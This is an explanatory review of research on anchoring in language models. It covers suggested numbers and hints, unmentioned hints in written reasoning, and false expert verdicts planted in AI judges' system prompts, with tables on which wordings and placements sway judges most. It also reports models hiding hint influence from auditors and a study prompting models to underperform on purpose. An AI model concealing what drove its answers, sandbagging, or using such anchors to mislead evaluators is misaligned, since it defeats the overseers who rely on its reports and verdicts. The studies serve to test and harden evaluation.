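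*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured anchoring in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with an index on which 0 means that the anchor had no effect and 1 means that the answer moved as far as the anchor did. The median was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The human figure is about 0.49. Naming the anchoring effect to the model didn't reduce the anchor's influence. For an invented quantity, the model has little besides the anchor to go on, so repeating it may be sensible. The test had no questions on which the model had partial knowledge, where it would be easier to tell a bias from a reasonable use of evidence.

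Resisting an anchor is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct, since a model can keep a wrong answer for the same reason it keeps a right one.

### Where the anchor acts inside the model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers have tried to find the layers where an anchor takes effect. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) began by assembling SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions whose answers models were unlikely to know. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether a quantity was higher or lower than an anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 came after an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. Huang, Bie and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically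 significant and large. The share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 22.0% for Qwen3-235B with reasoning on.

Huang and colleagues then used causal tracing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This method disrupts the model's processing of a prompt, then restores the original internal activity at one place at a time to measure how much each contributes to the answer. In ten anchored questions, activity at the anchor's words affected the answer only before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning could dilute it.

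Owusu and colleagues found that the location of the anchor's effect within a model varies between models. They ranked the connections between a model's components by how much each contributed to the effect. The important connections were mostly in earlier layers in Llama, but more often in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their most important connections, which suggests that each model processes both in much the same way.

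If reasoning dilutes an anchor, reasoning models should do better. The two in the SynAnchors test did have the lowest shares, but the margin was small. DeepSeek-R1 had 25.0%, and GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, had 27.3%. The models also differed in size and training. Huang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by trying several remedies on two models. The figures are the percentage of questions that remained anchored.

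| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Supply relevant background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to refine its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tune it on unbiased conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Contrast the predictions of early and final layers | 37.5–38.5 | 38.0–40.0 |
| Have the model set its own standard first, then answer | 24.7 | 40.8 |

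Asking the model to set its own standard before answering gave the largest improvement, but only in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 43.3% to 34.5% but raised it on questions with irrelevant numbers from 35.0% to 50.0%. Telling the models to think carefully made both slightly worse.

Researchers can also study an anchor's influence by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the probability of each answer changes. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) did this with six small or older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Each prompt asked for a percentage and had four parts, one of which was the anchor. An attribution score measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of the candidate answers, averaged over every combination of the other three parts. Higher anchors mostly raised the expected answer, but in GPT-Neo-125M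 the attribution score often fell at the same time.

The two measures can disagree because the attribution score is an average over all 101 candidates from 0% to 100%, while the expected answer depends only on how likely the candidates are relative to one another. If the anchor makes every candidate more likely, the attribution score rises but the expected answer would stay the same. An attribution score of this kind therefore can't replace a comparison of the answers themselves.

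### Does the written reasoning reveal the anchor?

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning often doesn't mention the influence of a suggested answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and examined the 10,276 runs in which a hint changed the answer. The share of these runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that played on sycophancy, the share was 53.9%. Earlier work found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

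In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgements, but the final answers may lack them simply because they omit much of the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same runs gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

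*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that models deliberately omit hints they have noticed, but its evidence only partly supports this. Mehta gave 11 models questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 runs, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed it, they answered yes in 99.4%. However, the 20.7% includes runs in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report, and the follow-up question may have encouraged models to answer yes. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported finding one 68.2% of the time. When the questions did contain hints, models followed 53.2% of them with this instruction and 29.5% without it, though the questions in the two conditions weren't matched.

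In a separate test, Mehta found that models followed 45.5% of hints attributed to a user who was usually right, but only 8.2% of hints in a tag that imitated a system message inside the question. Models do not necessarily give such imitations the same authority as a real system prompt.

Mentioning an anchor and resisting it are also separate abilities. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added irrelevant details, stray numbers or a friend's wrong answer to 500 mathematics word problems. GPT-4o went from right to wrong in 1.3% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.2%, yet Claude flagged the added text in its reasoning in 75.0% of trials and GPT-4o in 13.0%. Both models solved over 96% of the problems without the added text, so there were few borderline problems where it could change the answer. Claude had flagged the added text in 10 of the 18 trials where it caused an error,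 and GPT-4o in 4 of 19.

A model can openly endorse a suggestion in its reasoning and still choose a different answer. In one run that Guo and colleagues reproduce, SmolLM3 wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is," and then chose a different option from the dog's.

Models may be least likely to acknowledge a suggestion when it helps them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anyone auditing the model by reading its reasoning would miss nearly every case where a hint raised its score.

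## How can a misleading prompt seem to improve accuracy?

A suggestion raises a model's accuracy whenever it turns more wrong answers into right ones than right answers into wrong ones, even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve.

### How the flips add up

Subtracting clean accuracy A from the earlier formula for anchored accuracy, with h the harmful flip rate and g the helpful one, gives

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × g − A × h.

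If an anchor flips 20% of correct answers to wrong and 20% of wrong answers to correct, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 74%, while one with 30% rises to 38%. An anchor is therefore most likely to look useful with a weak model or a hard test. The two kinds of flip can also cancel out, as they roughly did for the most robust AI judge that Brown and colleagues tested with verdicts pointing either way.

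We can also divide the questions by whether the anchor is right. If it is right on a share f of them, then

anchored accuracy = f × (accuracy when the anchor is right) + (1 − f) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

The anchor gap is the difference between the two accuracies on the right, and it measures how strongly the model responds to the anchor. The share f depends only on how well the anchor matches the answer key.

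In the earlier four-option example, the model chose the correct answer with probability 0.60 on its own and 0.32 when someone suggested the most tempting wrong option. If the same push of 1.5 in log-odds favours the correct option instead, it multiplies that option's weight by 4.48, from 0.60 to 2.69, while the other three keep a combined weight of 0.40. The probability of a correct answer becomes 2.69/3.09, or about 0.87. On a test of many such questions, accuracy would depend on f as follows.

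| Share of right anchors, f | Calculation | Anchored accuracy | Change from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.87 + 0.75 × 0.32 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.32 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.32 | 0.76 | +0.16 |

The model's knowledge and susceptibility are the same in all three rows. A stronger push makes accuracy depend even more on f, and a model that always copied the anchor would have an accuracy of exactly f.

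A high f may come from an anchor whose source will be right just as often on new questions. An accidentally aligned anchor can produce the same score on this test, but then there is no reason to expect a good score on the next one.

### Right and wrong hints on the same problems

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the anchor gap. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four collections, three in mathematics and one in logic (UniADILR). The models had to work out each answer rather than choose from a list. In one version, the researchers added a sentence after the problem saying that the user's professor, a recognised authority, had given a particular answer. The table shows the accuracy they reported, with the numbers of correct and usable replies in brackets.

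| Problems | Model | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o | 17.5% (17/97) | 47.9% (46/96) | 18.9% (17/90) |
| AIME | Gemini | 68.5% (50/73) | 94.4% (67/71) | 62.9% (22/35) |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | GPT-4o | 67.7% (67/99) | 74.0% (74/100) | 72.7% (72/99) |
| GSM-Hard | Gemini | 68.0% (66/97) | 89.4% (84/94) | 44.9% (40/89) |
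| MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) | GPT-4o | 78.6% (77/98) | 86.0% (86/100) | 75.5% (74/98) |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 92.5% (86/93) | 96.7% (89/92) | 87.7% (71/81) |
| UniADILR (logic) | GPT-4o | 34.4% (31/90) | 54.1% (53/98) | 33.0% (31/94) |
| UniADILR | Gemini | 41.3% (38/92) | 77.3% (75/97) | 34.8% (32/92) |

Right hints raised accuracy in every row, and the largest gains came where the model had done badly without a hint. Accuracy was also higher in two cases where the hint was wrong. GPT-4o solved five more GSM-Hard problems with a wrong hint than without a hint, which could easily be chance on a test of 100. On AIME, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 18.9%, although it gave no more correct answers. The percentages cover only replies in the required format, and GPT-4o gave fewer of those when the hint was wrong.

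Leaving out unusable replies when calculating accuracy can hide serious damage. With a wrong hint, Gemini's accuracy on AIME fell by less than six points, but its number of correct, usable answers fell from 50 to 22. A second version of the hint imitated a line of restricted data accidentally left in the prompt. When that line contained a wrong answer, Gemini's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 92.5% to 94.4%, while its correct, usable answers fell from 86 to 67.

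With this second kind of hint, a weak model can gain accuracy even if few of the leaked answers happen to be right. On AIME, GPT-4o scored 70.8% when the leaked answer was right and 10.0% when it was wrong, compared with 17.5% without a hint. By the formula for f, leaked answers would raise its overall accuracy if they were right for more than about one problem in eight.

The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the hints that produced the gains. Marioriyad and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the reasoning referred to the hint. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o mentioned the professor's right answers in at most 4.2% of replies and Gemini in at most 10.6%. Gemini mentioned the professor's wrong answers much more often, in 25.7% to 62.9% of replies. When a leaked line gave the right answer, neither model mentioned it in more than 5.7% of replies on any collection.

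The wording of the hint also mattered. When the professor gave the right answer as a sum for the model to work out, Gemini mentioned it in 76% to 92% of replies and GPT-4o in 7% to 39%.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may not have copied it, because it has no need to mention the hint if it reached the same answer by itself. But independent solving can't explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME rose from 17.5% to 70.8% with leaked answers, which it mentioned only 3.1% of the time.

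In a test of AI tutoring, *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) found that a student's remark could raise a model's accuracy almost as much as it could lower it. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 MMLU questions, each with a remark from a simulated student at the start of the user message. The student either asked whether one option was correct or wavered between two. GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 68% without a remark, gained up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the correct option and lost up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The difference between the highest and lowest scores was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano but only 8 for GPT-4o.

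Here f depends on how much the students know. If we treat the two figures for GPT-4.1-nano as a pair, a class whose guesses were right 80% of the time would raise the model's accuracy by about 9 points, and a class whose guesses were right 20% of the time would lower it by about 9 points. Arvin warns that such a tutor could help knowledgeable students while reinforcing the misunderstandings of others.

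Most changed answers moved towards the student's suggestion. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions and to another option on only 2.8%. Some of the measured gain may not be an improvement, because about 6.5% of MMLU's official answers are wrong. On those questions, a student who suggests the official answer pulls the model towards a mistake that counts as correct.

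### When the prompt contains the number being scored

An anchor can raise a score without matching any particular answer if it matches the quantity the metric measures. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. The system prompt stayed the same. The user message either gave no error count or said the passage contained exactly N, N + 2 or N − 2 errors, where N was the true number.

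One of Yang's measures, Count-F1, compares the number of errors reported with the true number and ignores which errors they are. If the model reports M errors,

Count-F1 = 2 × min(M, N) / (M + N).

For one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no count, and scored 2 × 1/5 = 0.40. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unfounded ones, such as corrections of nonexistent spaces before punctuation. Its score rose to 2 × 4/10 = 0.80, although it had still found only one real error.

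The same pattern appeared on average in a follow-up with 83 passages, where stating the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 but the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04. The two scores use different scales, so these increases aren't directly comparable, but Yang found clear evidence of a larger rise in Count-F1 for five of the six models.

False counts could also help by offsetting mistakes that a model was already making. By default, GPT-5.4 reported far too many errors. In the table, the overlap score measures how well the errors it described matched those a human annotator marked.

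| Count in the prompt | Errors reported, compared with the true number | Count-F1 | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 too many | 0.582 | 0.201 |
| True count | 0.1 too many | 0.988 | 0.202 |
| Two too many | 2.0 too many | 0.821 | 0.170 |
| Two too few | 1.3 too few | 0.721 | 0.276 |

Both false counts raised GPT-5.4's Count-F1 because they brought the number of errors it reported closer to the true number. Its overlap score fell with the high count but rose with the low one. The rise was probably because this score penalises false alarms more than missed errors, so a model that reports too many errors can score higher by reporting fewer.

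The same inflated count had different effects on other models. Claude Haiku 4.5's average total was already close to correct, and its Count-F1 fell from 0.858 to 0.821. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to report about three errors too many, and the inflated count raised both its Count-F1 and its overlap score. Because a false count can coincide with better work, it is harder to dismiss every such gain as an artefact of the metric.

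Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely reacted to the stated count. But they reported two to three errors too few in every condition, so their stability doesn't show that they were judging the text well.

### Typical answers and favoured verdicts

A fixed number in a system prompt can reduce errors simply because it is close to the typical answer. For example, a courier firm might use a model to estimate delivery times, with an old line in the system prompt stating that deliveries take 40 minutes. Suppose the true times average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's own errors average zero, are unrelated to the true times and also have a standard deviation of 10.

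Suppose the model moves each estimate halfway towards 40. This halves its own error but adds half the distance between the true time and 40. Its typical error (root mean square) falls from 10 minutes to √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they reflect only half of the difference between a fast delivery and a slow one. If the firm expands into an area where deliveries average 70 minutes, the same line raises the typical error to about 16.6 minutes.

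If someone had calculated the 40-minute figure from current deliveries, it would be useful evidence, which forecasters call a base rate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and found that most made a negligible difference to accuracy, although references to base rates helped slightly. A leftover number can accidentally help in the same way while it stays close to the average.

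A model that consistently leans toward one answer on yes-or-no questions can score well if that answer suits the metric. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, with an error in only one note. A model that flags every note catches all the errors, and half of its flags are correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, is 2/3, even though it never judges both notes in a pair correctly.

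A model that is better at telling correct notes from incorrect ones can have a lower F1 score. UltraMedical 70B caught 47.0% of the errors and cleared 73.5% of the correct notes, which would give an F1 of about 0.54 on a balanced set. A system prompt that made it flag every note would raise that score, but the model would no longer distinguish correct notes from incorrect ones.

Zhang and Beheshti tested only the opposite of such a prompt, an instruction to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. It raised the share of pairs that a model judged correctly in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 12.8 points. With or without the instruction, at least 13 of the 15 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The instruction mostly changed which errors the models made.

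Whether a push towards "yes" helps also depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". The same push could correct one model's leaning and worsen another's.

### Favoured letters

In a multiple-choice test, a system prompt can change accuracy by changing which letters a model prefers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) used system prompts to tell three small models to "deliberately underperform" on questions with ten options, labelled A to J. This tested whether the models would recognise the correct answers and avoid them, which would push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. None did so in any of the four subjects.

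When told to do badly, Llama-3-8B gave E or F for 58% of its answers. Its overall accuracy in physics fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, but the effect depended on which letter was correct. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points on physics questions whose answer was A and rose by 32.7 points on those whose answer was E. If most of the correct answers had been E, the same instruction would have appeared to improve the model. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely did not follow the instruction, though Phi's existing tendency to answer J became stronger.

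Answer keys are often uneven enough that favoring one letter raises a model's score. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) examined 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, and A was correct for 28.9% of them. When Ovcharov hid the questions and showed only the options, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items and scored 29.2%. That is almost exactly what it would have scored by answering A every time, and slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing.

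The effect can be large in older models. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the correct answers in MMLU to positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Stronger models are less prone to position bias. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found none in eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, after shuffling the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For such models, a prompt that itself favours a letter is the greater risk.

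### Small tests and the best of many prompts

A lucky match between an anchor and the answer key is much more likely on a small test. A test might consist entirely of questions like the four-option example, each with an anchor picked at random from the four options. Accuracy averages about 0.43 across the three wrong anchors, so the anchors raise overall accuracy if more than about 39% of them are right. In the long run only 25% will be right, but on a 10-question test there is a 22% chance that at least four will be. The chance of at least eight right anchors on a 20-question test is 10%, and the chance of at least 40 on a 100-question test is below 0.1%.

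Chance can also make a reasonable change look better than it is. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers chose option D too often. Its developers had the model answer each question with the options in several orders and combined the results. Accuracy on their 50-question test rose from 84% to 92%, but only four answers had changed. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of all four helping would have been one in sixteen.

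Trying many prompts gives luck more opportunities. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set out a statistical model of this effect. Suppose that several new prompts are exactly as good as the original, and that any two of them differ in correctness on a share d of n test questions. The best one will then appear to beat the original by an average of about

κ × √(d / 2n),

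where κ depends on the number of new prompts and is 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. If d is 10%, the best of sixteen will show a gain of about 5.6 percentage points on 50 questions and 1.8 on 500, though its real gain is zero.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. Hu and Tang didn't study anchors, but a procedure that keeps whatever scores best would also keep a stray number or verdict that happened to raise the score on those questions.

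A published gain can be smaller than luck alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with Gemma 3 12B, measuring accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt improved on the original by 1.9 points, but if all 36 had been equally good, the best would still have appeared to gain an average of 2.7 points by chance.

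Across three benchmarks, four prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group it had originally handled worst. None of these gains replicated on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse.

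## What happens when a false verdict is put into an AI judge's system prompt?

A single sentence in the system prompt can make an AI judge reverse a verdict it has just confirmed for itself. Brown and colleagues gave four judges tools for checking the work under review, but the judges still reversed 11% to 38% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge, when the system prompt included a false verdict attributed to an expert.

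Tools can make an AI judge more accurate, but they don't help every judge. A text-only judge can only read the material it receives, while a judge with tools can run its own checks before deciding. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the written record of a task may leave out decisive facts, such as what a database contains after an AI agent has changed it. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long computer-use tasks, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed work) rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect the record with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

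### How the test worked

Each judge received the full record of an agent's attempt at a task and tools suited to the work, for example to run code, query a database or search the web. It had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had completed the task. The roughly 980 attempts came from five datasets covering databases, files, web research, command-line work and software bugs. Most of the correct verdicts came from automatic checks of the finished work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the database, file and web research datasets, used human annotators for the web research verdicts.

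The anchor was a sentence in the system prompt describing an expert review that never took place. It said that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and "determined with confidence" that the agent had either met all of the requirements or left some unmet, whichever contradicted the judge's own clean verdict. Each verdict is the majority of three runs.

### Accuracy with one or both kinds of flip

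The table shows accuracy in the clean condition, then with harmful flips only, then with both kinds of flip. The last two columns give the flip rates.

| Judge | Clean | Harmful flips only | Both kinds | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
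| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Counting only harmful flips shows what would happen if an attacker knew which verdicts were correct and contradicted only those. Opus, the most accurate judge in the clean condition, would become the least accurate. The four judges' accuracies in the clean condition were within six percentage points of one another, so the judges differed much more in how readily they deferred than in how well they judged.

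Sonnet's accuracy barely changed with the false verdict in its system prompt, rising from 74.7% to 75.1%, even though 159 of its verdicts flipped. Of these, 81 went from wrong to right and 78 from right to wrong, a net gain of three correct verdicts. Comparing only the accuracy totals would suggest that the false verdict had no effect.

In the condition with both kinds of flip, which Brown and colleagues call "untargeted", the anchor wasn't random. It was right only where the judge had been wrong, which was 24% of the time for Opus and 25% for Sonnet. Brown and colleagues liken this condition to a stale verdict left in a prompt, which might point either way, but a real reviewer's note would often agree with the judge.

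We can estimate the effect of such a note by assuming that it changes nothing when it agrees with the judge, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the note is right on a share r of attempts, the change in Opus's number of correct verdicts is

150 × r − 287 × (1 − r).

A note that is right less than about 66% of the time would lower Opus's accuracy. Sonnet's break-even point is about 49%. A note chosen by coin toss would reduce Opus's accuracy to about 69% and leave Sonnet's at about 75%.

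Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated the comparison with identical instructions. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

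Brown and colleagues used majority votes, which reduce this kind of noise, but they did not report a second clean condition to measure what remains. In one web-research task they reproduce, the clean judge passed the work twice and failed it once. Some of Sonnet's 159 changed verdicts (16% of its total) may therefore be ordinary variation. Opus changed 45% of its verdicts, which is hard to explain as ordinary variation.

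### From 3% to 77%

Harmful flip rates varied far more from dataset to dataset than overall rates did from judge to judge. Each cell shows how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong when a false verdict was added to its system prompt.

| Work under review | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29 of 61 (48%) | 15 of 57 (26%) | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 46 (48%) |
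| Files | 43 of 107 (40%) | 10 of 97 (10%) | 43 of 76 (57%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Web research | 41 of 113 (36%) | 30 of 110 (27%) | 15 of 107 (14%) | 7 of 109 (6%) |
| Command-line tasks | 28 of 71 (39%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 13 of 93 (14%) |
| Software bugs | 146 of 395 (37%) | 10 of 393 (3%) | 47 of 392 (12%) | 129 of 357 (36%) |

Brown and colleagues report that the anchor overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which fits Opus's overall rate of 38% rather than the rate on the worst dataset. Across all four judges, the anchor overturned 25% of correct verdicts. The unweighted average of the 20 judge-dataset cells is higher, at 31%, because the small database and file sets had some of the highest rates, while the software set, with about half of all attempts, had some of the lowest.

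The 77% for Qwen on databases is the least certain of these figures. If the 47 attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 86%. But the database attempts in AJ-Bench cover only 18 tasks, so many of the 47 are repeats of a task already counted, and the real uncertainty is larger.

Sonnet's apparent robustness also depends on the mix of datasets. Sonnet produced the attempts at the software-bug and command-line tasks, and Brown and colleagues note that a preference for its own work could have kept its flip rate low there. On the other three datasets, Sonnet's harmful flip rate was 21%, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 22%, while the rates for Opus and Qwen were both about 40%.

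On four of the five datasets, false verdicts were more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. In web research, a false fail verdict overturned 53% of correct passes, while a false pass verdict overturned 14% of correct fails. The exception was the software bug dataset, SWE-bench Verified, where the figures were 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the passing tests in the agent's record may be hard for a judge to dismiss, and that the judges may have seen this widely used dataset during training.

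That dataset has known flaws in its answer key, and some of its problems have leaked into models' training data. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject working solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also recall details of some problems or solutions. When the tests reject a working fix, an anchor that persuades a judge to fail it can count as a "helpful" flip because the new verdict matches the wrong official answer, as can happen with MMLU.

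### Confirming 200 rows, then failing the work

In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a table. Without an anchor, the judge queried the database, found all 200 rows, checked several of them and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With an anchor citing an expert's claim that the agent had definitely not succeeded, the judge made the same checks and described the evidence as clear. It then ran more queries to reconcile the two, found nothing wrong, and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7. It wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," and listed the expert's claim as a piece of evidence.

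Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. The judge investigates much as before and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses its verdict to match the anchor. They also describe hallucination, where the judge invents support for the anchor. In the database task, the judge might have claimed that rows were missing or made up a requirement. The third failure is under-investigation, where the judge stops at the first sign that the anchor is right, perhaps before counting the rows.

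Both happened in other tasks. One agent correctly sorted nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed this, then failed the work for sorting a backup copy, although its own check showed that the "backup" was the folder under review. Another agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table with 12 rows. In the clean condition, the judge counted the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When the judge was given an anchor stating that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and gave a score of 95.

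To find out how common each type of failure was, Brown and colleagues had three models compare the anchored runs with the clean ones and vote on a cause. Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips for Opus and 67% for Sonnet. The other two judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. Brown and colleagues wonder whether more capable judges defer more, but with only four judges they can't separate the effect of capability from that of the company that trained the model.

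The models' vote overstated hallucination. The models blamed it for 26 of 97 harmful flips, while three people who labelled the same flips without seeing the models' answers blamed it for nine (9%). The people put 73% of the flips down to over-trust and 18% to under-investigation.

The Claude judges' harmful flip rate rose with the number of turns they spent investigating, though the correlations were weak (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). The other two judges flipped less often in longer runs. Over-trust helps explain the Claude result, because a judge that has already found the decisive evidence gains little from finding it again.

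This doesn't show that extra checking made the Claude judges worse, because Brown and colleagues observed the length of each run but did not control it. Ambiguous work may lead to both more checks and more flips. A conflict between the evidence and the anchor can also lengthen a run, as it did in the database example.

### Wording, source, confidence and placement

Brown and colleagues used a more sensitive measure to test which features of the anchor mattered. They gave Sonnet failed attempts and a list of seven or nine possible kinds of error, and asked it which were present. The anchor said the attempt contained all of them. Sonnet left some errors unmarked without the anchor, and the effect is the share of those that it marked with the anchor. If it marked two of seven errors without the anchor and five with it, the anchor added three of a possible five, an effect of 60%.

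| Feature | Version of the anchor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the attempt as having them | 46% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | None | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another AI judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
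| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | End of the system prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the agent's record | 66% |
| | One assistant message after the record | 43% |
| | 5 assistant messages within the record | 34% |
| | 25 assistant messages within the record | 42% |

A plain statement of fact had much more effect than a request to check. A note that named an expert source but made no claim had about as much effect as a placebo prompt. Putting 25 copies of the statement inside the record had less effect than putting one in the system prompt.

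These percentages measure how far Sonnet's judgments moved. Some of the errors it added may have been real, because all the attempts had failed and there was no answer key for the kinds of error. Two differently worded statements attributed to an expert had effects of 65% and 80%, so small differences between sources may also reflect their wording.

Judges without tools also give weight to a claimed source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts with false labels saying who had written them. The models favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown authors. Brown and colleagues found the last two reversed, with a claim from another AI judge having less effect than one with no source. The comparison is loose because the first study labelled the author of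 the work and the second labelled its reviewer. The judges in the first study almost never mentioned the source in their explanations, whereas the judge in the database example said it was deferring.

Few real prompts would be as emphatic as the main anchor, which was deliberately blunt, so Brown and colleagues also tried a hesitant one. In this version, someone admitted to having only skimmed the work but thought it might be incomplete. It still overturned 8% of correct verdicts (from 7% for Sonnet to 14% for Qwen), compared with 26% for the confident expert in a matched test. Rates this low are harder to separate from ordinary variation without a repeated clean condition. The hesitant remark differed from the expert's in both source and confidence, so the result can't show which difference weakened the effect.

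### Were the helpful flips improvements?

About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. In one task, an agent claimed a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites, but the web page with the list was blocked. The clean judge assumed the claim was true and passed the work. After reading that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list and correctly failed the work.

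The same three models that classified the harmful flips sorted the helpful ones by cause:

- 29% were deference, in which the judge adopted the anchor's verdict without new evidence
- 33% were better investigation, in which a new check settled the matter
- 38% were re-weighing, in which the judge reached a different verdict from evidence it already had.

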